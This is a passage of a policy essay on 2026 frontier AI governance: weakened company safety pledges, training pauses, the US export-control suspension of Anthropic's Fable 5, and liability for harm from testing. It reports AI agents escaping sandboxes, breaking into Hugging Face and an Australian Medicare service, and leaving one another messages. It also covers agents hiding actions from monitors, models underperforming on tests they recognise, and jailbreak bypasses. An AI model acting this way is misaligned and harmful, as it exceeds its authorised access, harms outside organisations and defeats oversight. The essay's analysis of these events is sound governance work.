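The February change was also less abrupt than it looked. Stelling and colleagues found that the previous policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Stelling and colleagues also credited the company with explaining the new version at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for theirs.

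The explanation also affects whether Anthropic kept its Seoul commitments. They make no exception for a company whose rivals carry on, but the governments and companies that drafted them let signatories change their approach if they give public reasons. This provision covers the promise not to develop or deploy, so Anthropic can claim to have kept to the letter of the commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some by adding conditions about competitors. Anthropic still received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

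Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models openly and leave safety controls to the customer. These are reasons to treat the grades as informed opinion, but the companies' own documents confirm much of the finding about pauses.

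If one company makes its pledge depend on what its rivals do, the pledge can work like the understanding in the repeated example, where each side holds back as long as the other does. But when four companies in a close race all make such pledges, each can cite the other three as a reason to continue, and none has to stop first. For the pledges to work, the companies would need some way to check one another's conduct, and the terms would have to be fairly stable. Anthropic issued four further versions of its policy between 2 April and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision may show that a company is learning, but competitors can't rely much on terms that keep changing.

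### The pauses of 2026

A few months after weakening these promises, the leading companies held back more than they ever had. The closest case to the two-company example had already occurred in the spring, when OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 within weeks of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic's public release, Fable 5, followed in June. The events followed the order the example predicts, but this does not show that competition caused either release, since OpenAI had never promised to wait and both companies had safeguards they considered adequate.

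#### OpenAI

OpenAI's restraint in August was more expensive. After its agents broke into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities, the company paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security rules caused "significant costs and delays" to research, and that a significant number of projects were still waiting for safer computing environments in mid-August.

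Some of the costs continued after training restarted. OpenAI extended its monitoring to far more of its models' activity, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company also applied its strictest controls to Astra before confirming that the model was Critical. This is good evidence for safety frameworks, because a threshold written in advance made the company spend money on a danger it might have preferred to leave uncertain.

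In September OpenAI stopped training again, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environments and found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The company repaired these flaws before it resumed training.

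The two stoppages lasted about 25 days in total. A comparable model was on sale within 23 days of the announcement of Mythos Preview, so a company that paused for that long could lose its lead.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release is a stronger sign that a company will keep costly commitments than pausing training, since customers and investors notice it and a rival can fill the gap.

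#### Anthropic and the call to slow down

Anthropic said in a post of 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for embedded evaluators, co-ordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and co-operation between countries. Anthropic committed to only the first of these on its own.

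Amodei therefore made the easier promise unconditionally and made slowing down depend on an agreement with others. The two-company example suggests that this was the realistic choice. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to control the pace of frontier development, while Huang opposed a co-ordinated pause, as he had at the meeting in Scotland. Competitors who agree to delay their products may also need assurance that this does not break competition law, which exists largely to prevent such agreements.

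#### How much the pauses prove

The pauses show that a company will sometimes make a serious sacrifice without a law compelling it. They are weaker evidence that companies will hold back whenever the public needs them to. In August and September, OpenAI was responding to its own models getting out of its systems. Such accidents expose a developer to lawsuits, angry customers and political attention, so carrying on may well have hurt OpenAI more than it helped. A model that behaves well in the laboratory but helps criminals after its release harms mostly other people, so the developer has less reason to stop.

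OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

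The restraint was also temporary. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers. This did not break a commitment, because the company had restricted access to the model but had never promised to stop developing such abilities. The release shows that the pauses allowed time for repairs but did not change the direction of the work. The Joint Commitment does not require anyone to pause.

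### Chemicals, nuclear power and aviation

Older industries have tried to manage dangerous technology through voluntary programmes, with very different results. Comparing these programmes helps to identify the conditions needed for companies to keep their promises.

#### Responsible Care

In the late 1980s American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution and safety. The industry wanted to recover public trust after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. For many years the trade association did not require members to have an outsider certify that they followed the codes, and it did little to punish members that broke them.

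*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants outside the programme. A likely explanation is that membership improved a company's reputation whether or not the company changed its behaviour.

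The same two researchers found in a separate study that the programme reduced accidents. The two results are compatible because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and alarms its neighbours, whereas routine pollution mostly harms people who may never trace it to its source. AI developers face a similar difference between agents that escape during training and criminals who misuse a model after release. The chemical industry's record suggests that voluntary promises should work better against escapes than against misuse.

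Responsible Care is also a reason for caution about the high scores of Frontier Model Forum members on the White House pledges. Companies that join an industry body may already differ from those that don't, so membership may not explain the scores. King and Lenox addressed this problem by comparing how much companies improved, and nobody has yet done the same for the Forum.

#### Nuclear power

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO sends teams of experienced engineers, many on loan from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. It keeps the reports confidential, which encourages staff to be frank, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others.

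Embarrassment is only part of the pressure behind INPO's assessments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant, and the industry's insurer takes the assessments into account. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with too little effect. The company acted only after the commission closed the plant in 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. Senior executives left the company after further pressure from INPO.

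Nuclear companies also had unusually strong reasons to help one another. Most sold electricity in their own region and did not compete for customers, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. They expected that another serious accident anywhere in the country would turn the public against all of them.

#### Aviation

Airlines compete, but they have shared safety information for decades. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others. To encourage reporting, the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. In the late 1990s airlines, manufacturers and the regulator formed a team to study accident data and agree on remedies. The regulator credits this work with helping to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83% in about ten years, though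 better aircraft and training must also have contributed.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied aviation and nuclear power and concluded that industry groups had been key to making both safer. They think AI groups such as the Frontier Model Forum could serve a similar purpose. Wildeford adds that early airlines' voluntary standards later became the basis of formal rules, so a voluntary commitment can show lawmakers what works. It can also influence courts, which often judge negligence by what similar companies normally do. But he warns that aviation had decades to turn voluntary standards into rules and could learn from its crashes, while AI may develop too quickly for that and some of its failures may be too large to learn from.

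#### The conditions in frontier AI

| Condition | Chemicals, early Responsible Care | Nuclear power | Aviation | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders check conduct | Rarely | Yes, through INPO and the regulator | Yes | Some testing and pilot reviews |
| An authority can stop dangerous activity | Only under separate pollution laws | Yes | Yes | Yes for models on the EU market; no general power in the US |
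| Poor safety costs the company money | Mainly after accidents | Yes, through insurance and shutdowns | Yes, through grounded aircraft and lost passengers | Sometimes, but the law on liability is unsettled |
| Companies share safety lessons | To some extent | Yes | Yes | To some extent |
| Rivals profit from one company's caution | To some extent | Hardly at all | To some extent | Yes, often within weeks |

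Frontier AI has some of the conditions that helped nuclear power and aviation. A handful of companies build the leading models, they already have an industry body, and a disaster at one could lead to strict rules for all of them. The companies have also begun to disclose failures. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But those were mostly warnings to the organisations concerned, whereas an airline's report of a near miss goes into a collection that its competitors can also learn from.

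In the United States, frontier AI is most like the early chemical programme because companies generally face no penalty for breaking a promise. California can fine companies for breaking a published framework, but the fines are small and give companies a reason to promise less. AI companies are also at a disadvantage because they compete more intensely than the nuclear or chemical companies did.

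Some of these conditions would be easier to meet than others. Governments can't easily make developers stop competing, but evaluators with access to several companies could confirm to each that the others had stopped a training run. A developer whose pledge depended on what its rivals did would then have to act on the evaluators' findings instead of assuming that its rivals were continuing.

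## Whether governments can judge and act before harm

Companies find it hard to hold back while rivals press ahead, so supporters of binding rules would give a public authority the final decision on a dangerous model. That authority would need to know what the model can do, have the legal power to act on that knowledge, and use that power fairly. A government may have one of these abilities without the others. In June 2026 the United States had no licensing system for AI, and President Trump had just signed an order disclaiming one. Yet his officials forced two of the most capable models offline worldwide within about a day of a warning.

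### What government testers can find out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models before release. They measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and try to bypass the models' safeguards. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that CAISI has focused since 2025 on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. By October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most people still know it by its old name.

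Both bodies need a developer's consent to test its models. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) describes CAISI's tests of the leading models as voluntary, and no British law obliges a developer to give AISI access. Developers also decide how much the testers see. Mehta points out that national institutes often get less access than a company's own testers, and that some models can deliberately do badly on tests they recognise. If the result is bad, the institute can tell the developer and its own government, but it cannot delay the release. The EU's AI Office is better placed because the European Commission can act on its findings.

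Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, went through such tests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the launch planned for 9 June and that the government did not object.

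Two days after the launch, Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models and has invested in the company, sent officials a warning. The government's testers had either missed something important or seen weaknesses of this kind and thought them tolerable. The public cannot tell which, because it has only Anthropic's account of the tests. In either case, Amazon's warning suggests that an authority needs reports from outsiders as well as its own laboratory.

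### The order Trump postponed and then signed

On 20 May the White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. Trump called off the signing about three hours before it was due, telling reporters he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) stress how mild the draft was, since it disclaimed any mandatory authority. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had warned him that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

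Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June without a ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called it nearly identical to the May draft, though the government's early access had shrunk from a maximum of 90 days to 30.

The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a review of models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. The order creates no compulsory licence, according to the White House text, so a bad test result has no legal consequence under it.

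On the day of signing, the White House insisted that it was not overseeing all new models and called such oversight overreach, according to Fortune (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to stop a new model.

### The directive of 12 June

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials about a report in which its researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Digital Today reports that the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient. In calls on Friday, officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the bypass was narrow and not a serious threat.

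Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get government approval before giving access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about ten that night, three days after its launch.

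*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the department sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security pointed out that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained it.

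The letter's legality is doubtful. The essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Neither the rule nor the statute establishes that using a model counts as exporting it. A user receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, and Commerce said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not release it.

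The department could reply that rivals can copy part of the technology by training their own models on thousands of Fable's answers, a practice Anthropic has complained about. Lawfare found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. But Anthropic had obeyed the order within hours, so it hardly mattered to the models' users whether a court would later uphold it.

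### How access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where several agencies examined its changes to the safeguards. A US official told Axios, in *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), that CAISI and the NSA found the first changes inadequate and that Anthropic then made more. Anthropic could not ignore such a finding in June, as a developer could have before the launch, because the Commerce Department controlled when the models returned.

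On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put their number at more than 100, all in the United States. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable stayed offline.

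He ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised officials computing power for government tests and earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security.

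Anthropic had reasons to accept these terms whether or not it agreed with the finding. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products. The government also kept informal control after the order ended, as Anthropic was still consulting it about which other domestic and foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

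The episode also affected OpenAI, which nobody had accused of anything. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, quotes OpenAI as calling this a "short-term step" taken at the government's request.

### Who was right about the finding

Officials had a warning from a company with a large stake in Anthropic's success. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so bypassing Fable's safeguards might have given users the abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Nobody could establish in an afternoon how much access this bypass gave. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The White House called the export controls a last resort after hours of persuasion,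 and a source familiar with its thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic.

Anthropic answered that the finding added nothing to what attackers could already do. It said the flaws in the report were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including some much weaker than Fable, and all eight could reproduce the report's only demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same issue.

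Anthropic was probably right about the finding, based on the published evidence, but much of that evidence comes from Anthropic itself, and the NSA's review remains secret. The company had also said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, so officials had reason to ask whether this finding was an early sign of one. That concern would justify a short stop better than an 18-day one.

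The directive is hardest to explain for Mythos 5. Anthropic gave that model only to vetted partners and with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards changed little about Mythos's risk. Semafor reports a separate American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. If that was a motive, the list of approved organisations makes more sense as a response than a repair to Fable would. But Anthropic says the letter contained no specifics, which would have left it unable to address that concern.

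Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 30 June it asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

### Blocking a safe model or allowing an unsafe one

An authority with the power to stop a release can make two errors. It can block a model that is safe, or allow one that is not. Let *q* be the probability that the model is unsafe, *L* the loss from allowing an unsafe model, and *B* the loss from blocking a safe one. Blocking is the better choice if

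*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *B*.

In the earlier payment-systems example, where *L* is $10 billion and *B* is $100 million, blocking is better whenever *q* is above about 1%.

Tests are supposed to improve the estimate of *q*, but even a fairly good test produces many false alarms when few models are unsafe. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 models are unsafe, and a test correctly classifies 90% of both safe and unsafe models. It would flag 18 unsafe models and 98 safe ones.

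| | Test indicates danger | Test indicates safety |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unsafe models | 18 | 2 |
| 980 safe models | 98 | 882 |

An authority that blocked every model with a bad test result would block 116, and 98 of those (84%) would be safe. A second, equally accurate test of the 116 would clear about 88 safe models and 2 unsafe ones. Releasing the cleared models is worthwhile only if an unsafe release is less than about 49 times as harmful as a wrongful block. In the payment-systems example it is 100 times as harmful, so the authority should keep all 116 off the market until it has better evidence. The second test must also use a different method from the first, or it will repeat the same mistakes.

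A wrongful block can itself make people less safe. Axios reported that losing the two models had held back the cyber defences of America's allies. The new Anthropic classifier that helped end the dispute blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to tell how much safety the new ones added in return for the extra false alarms.

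Officials have more reason to fear allowing a dangerous model than blocking a useful one. If they allow a model and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital, people will know whom to blame, but few will hear of a flaw that a defender failed to find because a model was offline. A president worried about competition with China has the opposite bias, toward allowing models. In May Trump dropped even a voluntary review because it might slow American companies down, and 22 days later his administration shut down a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

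### What a fair procedure needs

A procedure cannot remove either error, but it can make both easier to notice and correct.

| | In June 2026 | In a fair procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | By Anthropic's account, only a verbal description from officials | Written findings, given to the developer in confidence, which a second team tries to reproduce |
| Standard | None published | A level of danger that the authority sets in advance for every developer |
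| Deadline | By Anthropic's account, 90 minutes for the company to comply; no public date for the government to decide | An emergency order that lapses after a fixed period unless the authority renews it with reasons |
| Appeal | The Commerce Department issued the order and decided when to end it | A quick hearing before somebody who did not issue the order |

The standard is the hardest part to write. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official was comparing whole models, while Anthropic, in its defence, compared what this particular bypass unlocked. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they give opposite answers about whether Fable should have stayed on sale.

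Anthropic has proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily people can learn it. By Anthropic's account, the June finding would score low on the first two, but it might still have been easy to use. As of June, Anthropic had not said how the four scores would combine. A public authority could adopt the scale, but it should decide for itself what score justifies an order, since the companies drafting the scale have an interest in where that threshold is set.

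An authority could issue the order first and hold the hearing afterwards, provided the order expires if nobody can defend it. This would answer officials who object that a hearing takes days while an attacker can use a bypass within hours. The authority could also share the evidence with the developer in confidence, in case publishing it would help criminals. Under these rules, the government might still have stopped Fable on 12 June, but it would have had to explain within a week or two why models that could do the same things remained on sale.

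American policy has not moved in this direction. An official announced in August that the voluntary review was ready, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the administration did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on 13 October that it was still unclear which models the review covered and whether a developer that joined could share a model with foreign governments. Whether such sharing is allowed could determine if AISI, which tested Fable before its launch, sees the next American model in time.

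Companies may have little choice about taking part. The same administration official said anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the government. Another person called the result a "de-facto licensing regime", which is what Sacks had feared in May, though it came from export law, not the voluntary review. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the September agreement with six companies as a move the other way, towards self-policing. But Trump has not given up the power that Lutnick used, and a developer planning a release has to allow for its being used again.

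### Routine supervision modelled on banking

In June, officials went from no formal review of a released model to a complete stop. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can tighten requirements gradually. Since the 2008 financial crisis, they have also practised macro-prudential supervision, in which they look for risks building up across many banks at once. Mehta proposes something similar for the models that AI companies use internally, before or instead of selling them.

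Under the proposal, company staff, outside researchers and government testers would report dangerous abilities and security failures to a public coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to specialists who already had a plan for that kind of danger. It would also track three indicators for each model.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | What it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | Training compute × autonomy × reach, with the last two on a scale from 0 to 1 | How much damage the model could do if it misbehaved |
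| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | Hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access | How thoroughly people have tried to make the model fail |
| Alignment Robustness Score | Consistency of safe behaviour under hostile prompts and long tasks, from 0 to 1 | How easily the model's safe behaviour breaks down |

Suppose a company's own staff test a model for 1,000 hours with full access, which has a weight of 1.0, and the coordinator gives them a weight of 0.3 for independence. They contribute 1,000 × 0.3 × 1.0 = 300 weighted hours. A fully independent government institute also tests for 1,000 hours, but can only send the model prompts, as any customer could. Mehta's provisional weight for that access is 0.2, so the institute contributes 200 weighted hours. Full access would raise its total to 1,000. The indicator would therefore show when an institute had spent months on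 a model without enough access to examine it properly.

A model with high compute at risk, little testing or a low robustness score would face tighter controls, such as isolation from networks, fewer tools, slower deployment or more audits. If a test showed that the model had crossed a capability threshold, its controls would tighten at once. Requirements would also rise across the industry when a Capability Surge Index showed that the leading companies' models were advancing unusually fast, and fall when progress slowed. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could choose how.

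The coordinator would also look for the same weakness at several companies, which would improve on what happened in June. If the experts who wrote to the administration were right, Amazon had found a problem that many models shared. Anthropic used this as a defence, which was fair because the government had singled it out. An authority responsible for the whole industry would have asked every developer about the weakness and perhaps required a small change from all of them. But the first version of the scheme would not have covered Fable after its launch, because Mehta leaves public releases for a later phase.

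The main index could miss the kind of surge it is meant to detect, because Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems of the day. If every company's models became twice as autonomous in a year, their autonomy scores would stay the same, and compute at risk would rise only if the models also used more computing power. Detecting such a surge would depend heavily on the threshold crossings and trends in benchmark results that Mehta uses to supplement the index.

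Companies could also manipulate the indicators, as banks have done with their own risk estimates. Mehta would limit this with standard scoring rules and outside audits. But bank supervisors can at least check a balance sheet, and a central bank can lend to a failing bank, whereas nobody can call back a model that has escaped. Officials might also trust the numbers too much, as Mehta acknowledges. He proposes testing the scheme in simulated emergencies, a sensible first step because there is no evidence yet that it works.

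Mehta warns that the coordinator could itself become a danger by punishing companies that had fallen out of political favour or using safety reports for surveillance. He wants legal limits on the use of the reports, review by courts, and an expiry date, so that the scheme would end unless legislators renewed it. These protections are especially important because he suggests that American companies send their reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. After June, a company would hesitate to tell that bureau about a weakness in its own model unless the law stopped officials from using the report to shut the model down without a hearing.

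## Who answers when testing itself causes harm

In June 2026, the US government took Fable 5 offline because strangers might misuse it. That same month, OpenAI models still in training entered Australian government websites without permission. In the second case, the company managing the risk caused the harm itself, with no criminal involved, and the people affected had never agreed to take part in a test.

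### What happened in 2026

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal-only research model could attack software. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, a closed environment intended to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out on 8 July and identified Hugging Face as a possible source of material useful for the test. They broke into parts of its live systems between 11 and 13 July and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

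Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and it reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

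OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to a cyber test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, so they shut it down and made repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

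The Australian case happened during training. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* recounts that an experimental model had to find how much public money the state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it could not find the figure, it broke into a statistics service run for Medicare, the national health scheme, and downloaded internal files and login credentials. OpenAI says the model did not reach patient records. The company apologised on 28 September and admitted that it should have sooner told the authorities about its first findings.

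After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations for similar cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had entered the live systems of real organisations. The models had reached the internet from a test environment run by an outside party. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July and the earliest test to April.

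Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has referred to other incidents, besides the Hugging Face attack, involving the UK AI Security Institute and the testing firm Irregular. Outside testers can find dangers that a developer has overlooked, but each also needs a test environment secure enough to contain the model.

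| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three cases | OpenAI and the Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | 11–13 July | From April | June |
| When the company knew | 20 July, after warning signs from May | Between 21 and 30 July | Some time before it told the authorities, by its own admission |
| When those affected knew | Hugging Face caught the attack itself and learned the source on 20 July | Unclear | By 26 September |
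| When the public knew | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role | 30 July | September |
| Who investigated | Hugging Face; OpenAI with the security firm CrowdStrike; METR and Redwood Research | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who bore the cost | Hugging Face for its own response, OpenAI for its inquiry | Presumably each organisation for its own checks, Anthropic for its search | Presumably the Australian authorities for their checks, OpenAI for its inquiry |

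Hugging Face waited a week after the attack to learn who was behind it. The Australian authorities waited about three months, as did the public in the earliest of Anthropic's cases. The wait was shortest for Hugging Face, a technology company that could detect the attack and reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions. A hospital or a small charity would probably have had to wait for the developer to notify it.

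SMARTmania reports that the commercial models Hugging Face first tried refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face finished the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

#### The search for further cases

OpenAI is still looking for other incidents. newmoney's *AI agents* reports that it is using AI to search 50 petabytes of records month by month, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, four Australian government bodies were among the more than 100 organisations OpenAI had warned by 26 September, and the number of Australian government sites has since grown to six. OpenAI also sends a notice when it is unsure whether the information was public, so a notice does not mean that an agent got in.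 The company expects to send more notices, some many months after the event.

Developers cannot always notify the people harmed by testing. Agents in OpenAI's research environment took 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded and copied them to outside hosting sites, where anyone with the link could open them. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* explains that OpenAI could not tell the users because it had removed the details linking the images to accounts. The removal was meant to protect the users' privacy.

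### Why controls at release come too late

Most safety frameworks and laws focus on when a developer offers a model to others. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it would never have reached that point. The EU's duties apply to models on its market, and this one was not. In August a group of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* mistakenly described the company as having "released" the model. The mistake is understandable because people are used to thinking that products become dangerous when they are released.

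A model can be more dangerous during testing than after release, because testers switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse so that they can measure the most it can do. OpenAI's agents ran without the classifiers and other protections that its customers' models have, and the company believes those protections would have flagged the attack as unsafe. OpenAI had also trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents. These qualities are useful in a product, but they also helped the agents keep going when some of their tasks turned out to be impossible.

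Such a test has to run with the safeguards off, because otherwise the developer would learn how well the model refuses rather than what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. The test environment therefore has to provide the protection. But agents that write software need to download other people's code, and OpenAI's agents escaped through the service that supplied it. Fully sealing the environment would make the test safer, but the test would then measure less of what the agents can do.

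Training needs the same protection. The Medicare model was answering a routine question about public spending, and nobody had asked it to attack anything, so a rule that covered only cyber tests would not have applied.

### The routes to accountability

#### Contracts

A contract between a developer and a testing firm can state who must check that the test environment is closed and who pays if it isn't. In Anthropic's cases, such terms could decide how the two sides divide a loss, but they would do little for the organisations whose systems the models entered, because those organisations were not parties to the contract. Developers could promise to compensate outsiders for losses their tests cause, much as OpenAI makes its Trusted Access customers cover claims from third parties.

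#### Negligence and product liability

Product liability fits these cases badly because it mainly concerns goods that a company sells or supplies, and OpenAI kept the research model in-house. Negligence fits better because it depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

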